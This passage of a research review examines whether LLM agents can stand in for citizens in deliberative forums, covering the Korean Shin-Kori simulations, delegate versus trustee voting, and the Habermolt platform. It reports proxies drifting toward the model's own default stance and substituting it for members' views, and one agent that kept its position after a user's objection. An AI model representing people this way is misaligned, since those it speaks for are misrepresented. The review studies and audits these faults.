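The first stage used 640 Korean personas, four for each combination of sex, age band, education and region. GPT-6-sol answered eight policy questions as each persona, choosing one of two positions on every question. The human answers came from two national surveys with about 3,000 respondents each.

Across the demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of people choosing it by 29 percentage points on average. Nearly all the personas preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61 per cent of people. Just 11 per cent of personas preferred tax breaks for families to cash, compared with 56 per cent of people. Averaged by question, the error was 31 points, while a forecast of an even split on every question would have been off by 9. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points.

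The personas also often got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons between two groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times. For example, personas over 60 supported tougher environmental penalties less than any other age group (32 per cent), whereas real people over 60 supported them slightly more than those under 30 (53 per cent against 49).

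Jang and colleagues also gave the personas the original survey questions, most of which ask for a first and second choice from a longer list. On three of these questions, each with eight or nine options, two personas with the same sex, age band, education and region chose the same pair 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two people matched in the same way. A discussion group drawn from these personas would therefore begin with far less disagreement than a group of people. On one question, so few personas took the less popular side that the researchers could not form a balanced group.

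### Debates and sealed monologues

In the second stage, groups of six agents debated, usually with three on each side. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides over three rounds, and on six of seven questions the even split turned into a clear majority. To test whether this was persuasion, the researchers ran the same agents without letting them see one another's contributions. An auditor could repeat the procedure for the insulation plan as follows.

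1. Ask each agent privately whether it supports the plan, with the two options in random order. Form groups with three agents on each side, and keep these answers out of all later prompts.
2. Run the debate. In each of three rounds, every agent speaks once, in random order. Its prompt contains its persona, the issue, the two positions and everything said so far, and asks for two to four sentences. After each round, repeat the private question with the transcript included.
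3. Run the sealed monologue. Use the same agents, prompts, settings and number of turns, but wherever the transcript appeared, include only the agent's own earlier turns. This applies to the private question as well as the speaking prompts.
4. Run the re-ask control. Put the private question to the same agents three more times, with no speaking and no transcript.
5. Repeat the sealed monologue, to see how much its result varies by chance.

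The main comparison is a subtraction:

effect of discussion = average number of supporters after the debate − average number after the monologue

For GPT-6-sol, the difference between the debate and monologue results was close to zero on most questions. On housing support, an average of 5.70 of the six agents ended on the first side after debating, and 5.55 did so after the monologue. Even allowing for sampling error, the average difference across all questions was less than half an agent for five of the six models, but it could have been larger for Qwen.

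Re-asking changed 16 per cent of GPT-6-sol's answers, and between 5 and 30 per cent across the six models, but it left the groups near their even split, so random variation can't explain the new majorities. The agents' own speeches probably caused them. The speaking prompt doesn't include the side an agent chose, so the agent may argue for the other one. Its next private answer then tends to agree with what it has just written.

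An average can hide effects that cancel out, such as one group moving towards the plan because of the discussion and another moving away. The researchers therefore also compared the results group by group:

excess = |debate − monologue| − |monologue − repeated monologue|

If a group ends with five supporters after the debate, three after the monologue and four after the repeat, the excess is 2 − 1 = 1 agent. The average excess was 0.32 agents for GPT-6-sol and was reliably above zero for five of the six models, so the agents influenced one another, but only a little. For GPT-6-sol, most of the effect came from the question on environmental penalties, the only one on which its personas had been fairly evenly divided.

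One reason for the small effect may be that the same model plays all six agents. An agent working alone can produce most of the arguments it would have met in the debate, whereas a tenant can't work out alone what a neighbour experienced during the last building works. We also don't know how people would do in the same test. If Goodin and Niemeyer are right that much of deliberation happens in people's heads, some people would also change their minds after writing out their reasons three times alone. An auditor could measure this cheaply by asking a few dozen members to do that writing exercise.

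### One line that stops agents changing their minds

The share of agents that changed sides also depended on a detail of the prompt. When the first speaking prompt included a line telling the agent which side it supported, the share fell from 48 per cent to zero for GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49 per cent to 1–15 per cent for the other models. Having the agent argue for its side in an opening speech had about the same effect.

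The agents seem to have stuck to what they had already said. When Jang and colleagues removed an agent's own turns from the transcript before asking the private question, movement rose again in every model. In a separate run with GPT-6-sol, removing an ally's turns made no difference. The researchers can't tell whether the agents were being consistent or had read the line as an instruction.

This is a serious problem for anyone building a tenants' proxy. The agent may abandon a tenant's real opinion without hearing an argument if the prompt leaves that opinion out, and may keep it whatever it hears if the prompt includes it, so neither version shows how a real tenant would respond to the discussion.

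### What transcript scores miss

Researchers often judge a discussion by scoring its transcript. The Discourse Quality Index, a standard tool, rates how well speakers justify their claims, whether they appeal to the common good and how respectfully they treat others. Jang and colleagues added a score for responding to earlier points, and had Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate GPT-6-sol's debates. The table compares ordinary debates with debates in which the prompt fixed the agents' positions.

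| | Ordinary debates | Positions fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who changed sides | 47% | 0% |
| Justification (0–3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Common good (0–2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Responding to others (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Agents giving reasons for both sides | 61% | 86% |

Debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as other debates on every measure except the common good. Sealed monologues scored slightly higher than debates for justification (2.15 against 1.95), even though their speakers had nobody to answer. The scores measure what agents write, and a model can reply courteously to an argument without changing its next private answer.

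Agents can also change their opinions without saying so in the discussion. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, found that agents rarely posted about changes of opinion that they revealed when asked privately. An auditor therefore has to ask the agents privately for their opinions throughout the discussion.

The scores are also unreliable. Two of the researchers rated 105 of the turns themselves, and their agreement on justification was only a little better than chance. GPT-6-sol rated the justification in its own debates at 2.75, while the two outside models gave the same debates 1.95.

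### The Shin-Kori poll

The third stage compared agents with people who had deliberated. In 2017 South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, suspended construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and promised to follow the recommendation of a citizens' panel. The panel's deliberation, which Participedia describes in detail, was based on Fishkin's deliberative poll. The organisers surveyed 20,000 people and selected 500 of the 5,981 who were willing to take part, balancing them by sex, age and initial opinion.

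Panel members received eleven video lectures and a 70-page book in which each side made its case, with the order reversed in half the copies. In October, 471 of them met for three days. They went through four cycles of presentations, an hour's discussion in groups of nine or ten, and questions to both sides. Many still complained that there was too little time to talk. In the final vote, 59.5 per cent chose to resume construction and 40.5 per cent to stop it for good, according to *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017).

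Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of first-survey respondents, matching the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. Each agent received a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. It then read two summaries, each about 340 Korean characters long, and debated in a group of six. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

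| | First survey | After information | After debate | After monologue | After debate, with real first answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
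| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

After the debate, all six models produced a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's decision. Letting the agents talk to one another did not reliably help, since the debate ended closer to the real result than the monologue did in two models and further from it in four.

The researchers acknowledge that the simulation was much thinner than the event, with two short summaries in place of a book, eleven lectures and three days of meetings. The agents also lacked the most useful item in each respondent's record, the answer to the first survey. When the researchers added it, five of the six models ended with a majority for resuming, but mostly because agents took the side they were told to take. Among agents whose answer after the summaries differed from the respondent's real answer, 88 to 100 per cent ended on the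 respondent's side. An auditor could get the same information from the survey without running a debate.

### The undecided

Those percentages leave out everyone who had not chosen a side, which in the panel was 35.8 per cent of members in the first survey and 3.3 per cent in the last. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) gives the best available figure for the survey in between, at the start of the three days. It reports about 130 undecided members then and about 13 at the end. These counts are rounded (3.3 per cent of 471 is 16 people, not 13), so the middle column of this table may be off by a few points.

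| Share of the whole panel | First survey | Before the three days | After the three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 37% | about 43% | 57% |
| Halt | 28% | about 29% | 39% |
| Undecided | 36% | about 28% | 3% |

About a quarter of the panel made up their minds during the three days. Among people who had chosen a side, the share who supported resuming barely changed, from 59.3 to 59.2 per cent, because support for both sides grew in about the same proportion. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, reports that most of those undecided at the start ended in favour of resuming. The head of the commission, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*, said that support had grown in every age group, especially among people in their twenties and thirties. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear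 energy* (2020) found that people who changed their minds moved in both directions, and that learning deepened political divides on the issue.

Counting the undecided panel members weakens the finding that the agents started in the wrong place. The agents had to choose a side, but more than a third of the panel chose neither. If those people had been forced to choose, support for resuming could have been anywhere from 37 to 72 per cent. Four of the six models started within that range, while DeepSeek and Qwen were clearly outside it.

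The verdict on the final result doesn't change, because with so few people still undecided, the panel's support for resuming must have been between 57 and 61 per cent, and no model came within 8 points of that range. Jang and colleagues also gave the agents an "undecided" option before and after the discussion. GPT-4.1-mini reproduced the general pattern quite well, with the undecided share falling from 37 to 9 per cent. But after the discussion, between 13 and 29 per cent of answers were in the wrong category, depending on the model.

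Over the three days, the no-change baseline would have misplaced about 25 answers in 100, so at least one model beat it. A better baseline assumes that undecided people will split the same way as those who have already chosen. From the first survey alone, it predicts 57 per cent for resuming and 43 per cent for halting, which misplaces 3 to 4 answers in 100. A second random sample of the same people would differ by about 3 in 100. This baseline benefits from hindsight, because the undecided might have split differently, but any simulated discussion should have to beat it.

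The models may also have been most wrong about undecided people. In the runs with restated answers, the agents standing in for them were not given one. If nearly all the other agents kept to the side they were given, the agents for undecided people must have leaned towards halting in most models, while most of the real undecided people chose to resume. A forecast of considered views matters most for these people, since a survey has no opinion of theirs to report.

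### Labels and disguised names

To test whether the source of an argument matters, the researchers showed each agent a statement opposing its current position. They presented the same statement as the agent's own last turn, as an expert's view, as another participant's view, or with no source. Of the GPT-6-sol agents, 93 per cent switched sides when the statement was presented as their own last turn, 75 per cent when it had no source, 34 per cent when it came from an expert and 18 per cent when it came from another participant. The participant label was the least persuasive for every model except Claude Haiku 5.5, for which the expert label was slightly less persuasive.

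People may well discount a stranger's argument too, so this alone doesn't prove a fault. An auditor can test whether they do by giving members the same statement under randomly assigned labels. But a speaker's label could easily distort a simulated meeting. If tenants take a neighbour's account of damp walls seriously but the agents discount it because it comes from "another participant", the simulation will underestimate the main benefit of bringing tenants together.

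A model tested on a past poll may have memorized the result. When asked directly, all six models correctly said that the Korean panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers therefore renamed the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2", disguised the nearby places, removed the date from the question and reran the simulation. No model came more than 2 points closer to the panel's result, so memorization does not explain why the simulations missed it.

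In the disguised run, however, three models moved further from the real result, with GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming falling from 45 to 19 per cent and Claude Haiku's from 37 to 20. The real names may have pulled these models towards the known outcome, though they could also have brought up other facts. A proxy tested on a famous past decision could therefore look better than it would on a new one. The disguised score is the safer guide, but the disguise was incomplete because the summaries still mentioned a well-known earthquake and a fault line.

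### When agents do give way

Other experiments make agents look much easier to influence. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, placed agents in networks and asked them yes-or-no questions about subjects such as green energy. Each prompt included the agent's previous answer, the percentage of its peers who disagreed, and an instruction to take their responses into account. Agents kept their answers under light pressure, then switched abruptly as disagreement grew. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini switched even when only a minority did.

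*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports 4,400 runs in which some agents were assigned to persuade others on 55 policy statements, using four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). With a single persuader, opinions generally moved towards its position. With two persuaders on opposite sides, agents ended much closer to the opinion the model gave with no persona or discussion. Agents who saw a persuader's posts tended to change their answer in the next round. This tendency was weaker for posts in which other agents passed on the message. These are statistical associations, since the study did not randomly assign which posts each agent saw.

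Much of the conflict with the Korean results comes from differences in experimental setup. The Korean debates had three agents on each side, which is closer to the case with two opposing persuaders, where the pressures partly cancel. Each agent also had three opponents among its five peers, or 60 per cent, which is too few to move Gemini 1.5 Flash but enough to move GPT-4o mini. Finally, the agents in the Korean debates had to work out their peers' positions from several speeches, whereas Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave their agents a single figure and told them to consider it.

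The findings on showing an agent its own earlier answer are harder to reconcile. Agents in the peer-pressure experiment saw their previous answer and still gave in to their peers, while a similar line in the prompt almost stopped agents from changing position in the Korean debates. The explicit instruction to consider peers may explain the difference, but the models also differed, and none of these studies ran the same models under both conditions. Until one does, an auditor should assume that a prompt writer can unintentionally make a proxy stubborn or compliant.

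### What a simulated discussion has to pass

The Korean study suggests a set of controls for any system whose makers claim that its agents deliberate. Several of these controls need answers from members, because agents should respond to each other as much as people do, and more responsiveness isn't always better.

| Control | What the auditor changes | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | Nobody speaks, and the question is the same | Opinions move more in the debate than here |
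| Sealed monologue, run twice | Each agent sees only its own turns | The debate differs from the monologue by more than the monologues differ from each other, and comes closer to members' final answers |
| Starting mix | Groups begin all in favour, all against or evenly split | The starting mix matters about as much as it does among members |
| Restated opinion | One line gives the agent its member's first answer | Agents change sides about as often as members |
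| Source labels | The same argument comes from different speakers | Labels matter about as much as they do to members |
| Disguised names | A past poll appears under invented names | The forecast is still accurate |

GPT-6-sol would also fail the starting-mix test. On six of seven questions, its groups ended with nearly the same views whether all, half or none of the agents had started in favour. Some groups ended with a majority for a position that no agent had held at the start.

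An organiser whose only claim is "54 per cent of tenants would support the plan after a day of discussion" can reasonably rely on the forecast, however it was produced, if the system has a record of getting such figures right. But if the sealed monologue is just as accurate, the organiser can skip the simulated debate. And if the agents hardly affect one another, the organiser can't use the system to answer questions about the meeting itself, such as whether tenants would reach a different view if landlords joined their groups.

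Simulated discussion is easier to justify as a way to collect arguments for people to consider. GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides. When their positions were fixed, the agents gave about as many reasons and covered both sides more often, so an organiser who only wants arguments should probably fix them. Fixing positions also keeps the minority from adopting the majority's position during the debate.

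Jang and colleagues could not test whether real people would make these arguments, because their human data recorded only opinions. This needs testing because people may raise concerns that the study materials barely cover. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, sorted the panel's written comments from the final survey by topic and found that local people, businesses and land came third, after nuclear power and renewable energy. Many members wanted compensation for residents near the plant, although the study materials had hardly mentioned it. Kim and Yim attribute this to a moving presentation just before the survey, which is plausible, but there was no comparison group that missed the presentation. An auditor can ask members an open question about their reasons and check how many of their concerns appear in the agents' list. A longer list of other arguments does not make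 up for leaving out a concern that members keep raising, such as compensation.

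## Testing whether the proxy repeats the model's own views

In the Korean debates, some groups of agents ended with a majority for a position that none of them had held at the start. Such a position may come from the model's default stance. A tenants' proxy that reverts to that stance may write convincingly about damp walls and still vote as the model would have voted if the prompt had not mentioned tenants.

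The further a question goes beyond what members have said, the more the model's default views can influence the proxy's answer. If a tenant has already given her opinion of the insulation plan in a survey, the proxy only has to repeat it. If she has answered questions about rent and heating but not the plan, the model has to infer her opinion. If the organisers want to know what she would conclude after a day of study, or what would be best for her, little in her record settles the answer, and the model gives whatever answer its training makes most likely. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* fits this account, because the models it tested became unreliable once they had to infer people's starting views.

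### Voting as a delegate and as a trustee

Suyash Fulay and colleagues tested the effect directly in *From Delegates to Trustees*, published in October 2025. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary American voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku cast these voters' votes on ten contested policies, such as universal healthcare, and five on which experts largely agree, such as requiring vaccination for public schools. Each policy came in two opposing wordings.

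To record the default stance, the researchers left out the biography and asked each model whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. Five delegate prompts asked how the voter would vote. Six trustee prompts asked for utility scores instead, meaning how good the result would be for the voter, from 0 to 100, if the policy passed and if it failed. Three of these asked for a short-term and a long-term score, which the researchers combined:

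utility = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

Here w is the weight on the long term, and the trustee votes yes if passing the policy has the higher utility. The other three prompts asked for a score for each of six five-year periods and discounted the later ones:

utility = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

When α is 1, all six periods count equally. When it is 0.5, the last counts for a thirty-second as much as the first.

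One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican manager at an arts organisation who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare because of her party and her belief in individual responsibility. As her trustee, Claude gave the policy scores of 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term if it passed, and 75 for the short term and 50 for the long term if it failed.

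| Weight on the long term | Utility if it passes | Utility if it fails | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 75 | No |
| 0.25 | 58.75 | 68.75 | No |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | No (a tie counts as no) |
| 0.75 | 66.25 | 56.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | Yes |

The vote flips to yes once the long term counts for more than half. But Claude supplied all four scores, and if it had scored the long-term result of failure at 70 instead of 50, no weight would have produced a yes. Maria's biography doesn't determine which number is right, so the default stance could easily influence the score.

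### Who moved towards the default

The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched the model's default. The trustee figures put most weight on the long term.

| | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
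| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Republicans shifted most. Weighted by each party's number of profiles, the overall rise in agreement is about 14 points. Republicans account for more than all of it because agreement fell slightly among Democrats. Random errors in the utility scores would push every group towards 50 per cent agreement, which might explain the Democrats' small fall but can't explain the Republicans' rise past 50 to 62 per cent.

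All four models favoured more immigration by default, and average support for it rose from 59 per cent with delegate prompts to 92 per cent with trustee prompts. When the policy was to reduce immigration, the share of votes against it also rose, from about 70 to 88 per cent, so a habit of answering yes doesn't explain the shift.

The reversed wordings exposed such a habit in GPT-4o mini. As a trustee, it voted for higher tariffs on behalf of 97 per cent of the voters under one wording, and for keeping tariffs low on behalf of all of them under the other. An auditor who had used only one wording would have reported that the model had a strong opinion about trade.

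On the policies with expert consensus, trustee prompts generally moved votes towards the experts' view, but GPT-4o mini's votes moved away from it on average. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. Agreement with experts rose from 68 to 87 per cent among Republican profiles and from 79 to 88 per cent among low-income ones. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustee prompts make votes better informed on settled questions but more biased on contested ones.

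The experiment can't show that these are two separate effects. On the consensus policies, the models' default answers matched the experts' in 39 of 40 cases, so a vote that moved towards the experts almost always moved towards the default too. To separate them, a study would need policies on which a model's default contradicts the experts. If the model's trustee votes still moved towards the experts on those policies, that would be evidence of better judgment.

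### When agreeing with the default is an error

A proxy that agrees with the default may still be right, because informed members might move the same way. The experiment can't test this, since its voters were invented and nobody deliberated. The delegate votes were also guesses, and Chen and colleagues found that models tend to exaggerate the gaps between groups. Real Republicans may therefore agree with the defaults more than 19 per cent of the time, and some of their apparent shift could simply correct that exaggeration.

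Results from America in One Room, the Dallas deliberation, suggest that the model's default can move in the same direction as members' views or in the opposite one. Support for admitting fewer refugees fell in both parties there, which is roughly the direction in which the trustee votes on immigration moved. Support for a $15 minimum wage also fell in both parties, but average support for a higher minimum wage rose from about 66 per cent with delegate prompts to 91 per cent with trustee prompts. The comparison is rough, because the proposals differ in their details and the voters met in 2019, but it shows why an auditor needs the change in members' own views as a reference.

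Predicting a considered view takes more inference than predicting today's vote, but it doesn't require the model to decide what is good for the voter. An auditor can run delegate, trustee and considered-view prompts on the same members. If the "considered" votes resemble the trustee votes but not the votes of members who deliberated, the model is probably substituting its own assessment for the members'.

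### Drift in simulated debates

Earlier evidence of drift came from now-obsolete models. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play Republicans and Democrats discussing gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, told only "You are an American", represented the default. Before the debate and after each round, every agent privately rated how serious the problem was.

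The default agent hardly moved, and the partisans drifted towards it. On three of the four topics it was closer to the Democrats, so the Republicans moved further. The Republicans drifted even when the default agent was absent, and when they talked only to other Republicans. Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B gave similar results.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed Mistral's default stance by fine-tuning it on 2,000 answers from a Republican agent, and reran the debates with the original personas. The partisan agents' ratings shifted in the direction of the training. This is stronger evidence than the drift alone, because the researchers controlled the change. However, the training may also have altered how Mistral portrayed a Democrat, so the result doesn't prove that the default stance alone caused the shift.

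Later studies only partly repeat the result. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican agents gradually moved towards the neutral position, while Democratic and neutral agents stayed fairly stable. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* used the same debate procedure on newer models and, for two of them, compared the debate results with the model's default answers, given without a persona. Evenly split groups on GPT-6-luna moved towards the default on both questions where the comparison was possible, but groups on GPT-4.1-mini moved away from it on all three questions where it was possible. On housing support, GPT-4.1-mini never chose the first position without a persona, yet an average of 3.9 of its six agents held that position at the end of the debate.

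The newest comparison across model families also found large differences. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents with firmly committed personas discuss electric car subsidies for 20 rounds. Agents on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed in two opposing camps, while 40 per cent of those on Claude Opus 5 changed sides. When the agents retook the survey without discussion, none changed sides on any of the five models tested.

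This seems to contradict the Korean finding that agents change sides even when they can't see one another's contributions, but the Korean agents still made speeches, whereas the agents in this control condition wrote nothing. Some of the agents on Claude Opus 5 could therefore have changed position because of their own arguments rather than their opponents'. The study also measured how far agents moved from their assigned side, not whether they moved toward the model's default.

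### Recording the default stance

The auditor first asks the model the assembly's own question many times, with no persona, in new sessions that reveal nothing about the user. A general political questionnaire is a poor substitute. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that an earlier study, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), placed most models on the left when they filled in questionnaires, but nearer the centre when they voted on 48 Swiss referendums. The earlier study used the official information texts for each vote, which resemble an assembly's briefing more than a questionnaire does.

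Refusals and neutral answers need their own categories, because an average can hide them. On a scale from 0 to 10, a system that refuses everyone and one that agrees with everyone could both average 5. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, varying what the user revealed about their politics. On abortion, GPT-5.5 adapted its position to each user, and Gemma 4 refused to take one. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never with anyone else. The auditor also has to repeat the recording for each release, since Grok's treatment of liberal and conservative users changed between versions 3 and 4.3 while its average position stayed about the same.

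A model may have no clear default on a question. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) counted a tendency as clear if at least half of a model's responses fell into one category. GPT had a clear tendency on 84 of 107 Swedish political issues, but on 77 of those it was usually neutral or ambivalent. DeepSeek had one on only 49, and on 38 of those it usually favoured the proposition. A proxy built on GPT might therefore drift towards neutrality, and one built on DeepSeek towards supporting the proposition.

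The wording of questions needs the same care. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that politically loaded terms shifted the stance models expressed and sometimes reversed it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that five models favoured "no" on English questions about legal texts, usually regardless of whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite bias in its votes on tariffs, so the auditor can't correct for a standard bias towards yes or no. It is safer to ask both "Should the council adopt the insulation plan?" and "Should the council reject the insulation plan?" If the model says yes to both, the auditor records no clear default.

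It also helps to record the model's answer for a generic persona, such as "a tenant". In the Korean study, GPT-6-sol with no persona chose adapting to floods and heatwaves over expanding renewable energy 1 per cent of the time. The share rose to 19 per cent for "a South Korean citizen" and 97 per cent for detailed personas, compared with 70 per cent in the human survey. The detailed personas were badly wrong because of how the model portrayed Koreans, not because they repeated its no-persona answer, so a test against that answer alone would have missed the error.

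### Comparing proxies with members

The auditor can now measure how far opinions move towards the default:

movement = |opinion before − default| − |opinion after − default|

The excess pull is the proxy's movement minus the members' movement. Suppose support among tenants rises from 36 to 54 per cent after a day of deliberation. Suppose also that three proxies, built on different model families, start from the same 36 per cent and receive the same briefing as the tenants.

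| | Default support | Proxy's final support | Proxy's movement | Tenants' movement | Excess pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Model B | 55% | 56% | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Model C | 10% | 25% | 11 | −18 | 29 |

Model A's proxy moves in the right direction, as a tenant persuaded by the briefing might. Comparing it with Model C makes persuasion a less believable explanation, because the models' final figures rank in the same order as their defaults even though the tenants and the briefing are the same. Model B's forecast is nearly perfect, but its default happens to be close to what the tenants concluded. Before trusting it, the auditor has to test it on questions where its default and members' considered views are far apart.

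Using several model families helps only if their default answers differ. In the study by Fulay and colleagues, all four models gave the same default answer to 16 of the 20 contested statements, so agreement between their proxies would be weak evidence that any of them is right. *Habermolt* also gives reason for caution, because agents that users hosted themselves, presumably on more varied models, wrote opinions as alike as those from the platform's own agents. With an open-weight model, the auditor can instead change the default answers by fine-tuning, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did, and check whether the forecasts shift the same way.

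The briefing may also change the model's default answers, so the auditor records them again afterwards, still without a persona. If the no-persona answers and every group's proxy answers move by about the same amount, the personas probably contribute little to the change. In the test by Wali and Tayyab, GPT-5.1's average hostility towards the other party rose by 0.37 points for Democratic personas, 0.41 for Republicans and 0.69 for independents. Among the real voters, it fell by 0.07, 0.37 and 0.26 respectively.

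The real groups also moved in a shared direction, so shared movement among proxies suggests a fault but doesn't prove one. A briefing that corrects a common mistake should move everyone the same way. If tenants, landlords and homeowners all become more favourable once they learn that the plan bans evictions, their proxies should too. To check whether the passage about evictions caused the proxies' change, the auditor can remove it from the briefing and run them again. If they become just as favourable without it, something else caused the change.

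## Asking members to judge and correct their proxy

A survey can show whether a tenants' proxy correctly predicts the level of support for the insulation plan, but not whether tenants would recognise the arguments it makes in their name. To find that out, an auditor has to show tenants what the proxy wrote. The auditor has to interpret their answers carefully, because people readily approve of fluent, agreeable text, and the people who are easiest to ask are often not the ones the proxy represents.

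### Approval from the people in the room

Fulay and Roy tried their "empty chair" tool for one hour of a three-day assembly on campus sustainability. In four groups, the 19 students drafted questions for a panel of experts, then read what one of the tool's invented stakeholders disagreed with or found missing.

The students gave the tool an average of 6.16 for prompting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. They rated the questions it wrote for the panel lower, at 5.42, and some found them too general or repetitive. Most went unused, but two groups adopted versions of one about what the university's policies would cost small businesses.

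Some students liked the invented life stories because they made a concern feel real. One student worried that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting people, and suggested that it list missing points without inventing a person to make them. In a later summary, Fulay and Roy report that students also doubted a model could accurately portray groups that are already underrepresented.

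None of these ratings is evidence that the personas represent their groups accurately. Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they never asked any business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them. One student praised a facilities-worker persona because such workers know where waste occurs, but only the university's facilities workers could say whether they share the persona's complaints. The students also preferred personas whose views were very different from their own. A developer who used their ratings to improve the tool might therefore make the personas disagree with students more than the real people would.

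### Agents that users can correct

The public platform *Habermolt* lets people check what an agent has said for them. By May 2026 it had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Each agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a written memory. It then joins deliberations on a schedule the user sets, choosing topics it judges it knows enough about. In each deliberation, it writes a short opinion and ranks proposed group statements. If the user sends it to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them on that topic.

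Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike than those they wrote after a topic interview. The average similarity between two opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 without the interview and 0.649 with it, where 1 is the maximum. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories of their users tended to write slightly more typical opinions. The correlation between the length of an agent's memory and its opinion's similarity to the others was +0.15.

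The most likely explanation is that agents fall back on the model's default stance when their users haven't discussed the topic. But only 33 opinions followed an interview, and users chose when to be interviewed, so they may have picked topics on which they had unusual views. The platform's prompt also instructed agents to open with a clear claim and avoid phrases such as "however", which could make opinions sound alike. And because the measure captures variety rather than accuracy, agents that made up opinions at random would score well on it.

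Users can edit or withdraw an opinion, or ask the agent to rewrite it. To encourage them, the platform sends a weekly e-mail that leads with the unreviewed action judged most likely to misrepresent the user and links to a page for correcting it. A model estimates this risk by comparing each unreviewed action with the user's stored memory. This method can miss an error in the memory itself, because an opinion based on a mistaken memory will match that memory.

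Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 were not necessarily satisfied. Low and Duys (2026), in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, conclude from running the platform that people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything.

The few written complaints show what users wanted to change. In 12 exchanges with their agents, users mostly toned down claims that were too strong, added considerations the agent had left out or asked for simpler language. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The ban on hedging may have caused some of these errors. Nine exchanges ended with the user saving a new version. In one of the other three, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still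 favoured world government, and the user gave up.

A saved correction usually updates the agent's memory but leaves its earlier opinions on similar topics unchanged. The platform also doesn't record whether the agent was wrong or the user changed their mind, and only the first means the agent misrepresented the user. An auditor can get a proper error rate by paying a random sample of users to review a random sample of opinions and asking them to choose between "this was never my view" and "this was my view, but I've changed my mind".

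### Why people approve too easily

Even people who check their agents may judge them too generously. Participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), a smaller study, gives reasons to doubt such answers.

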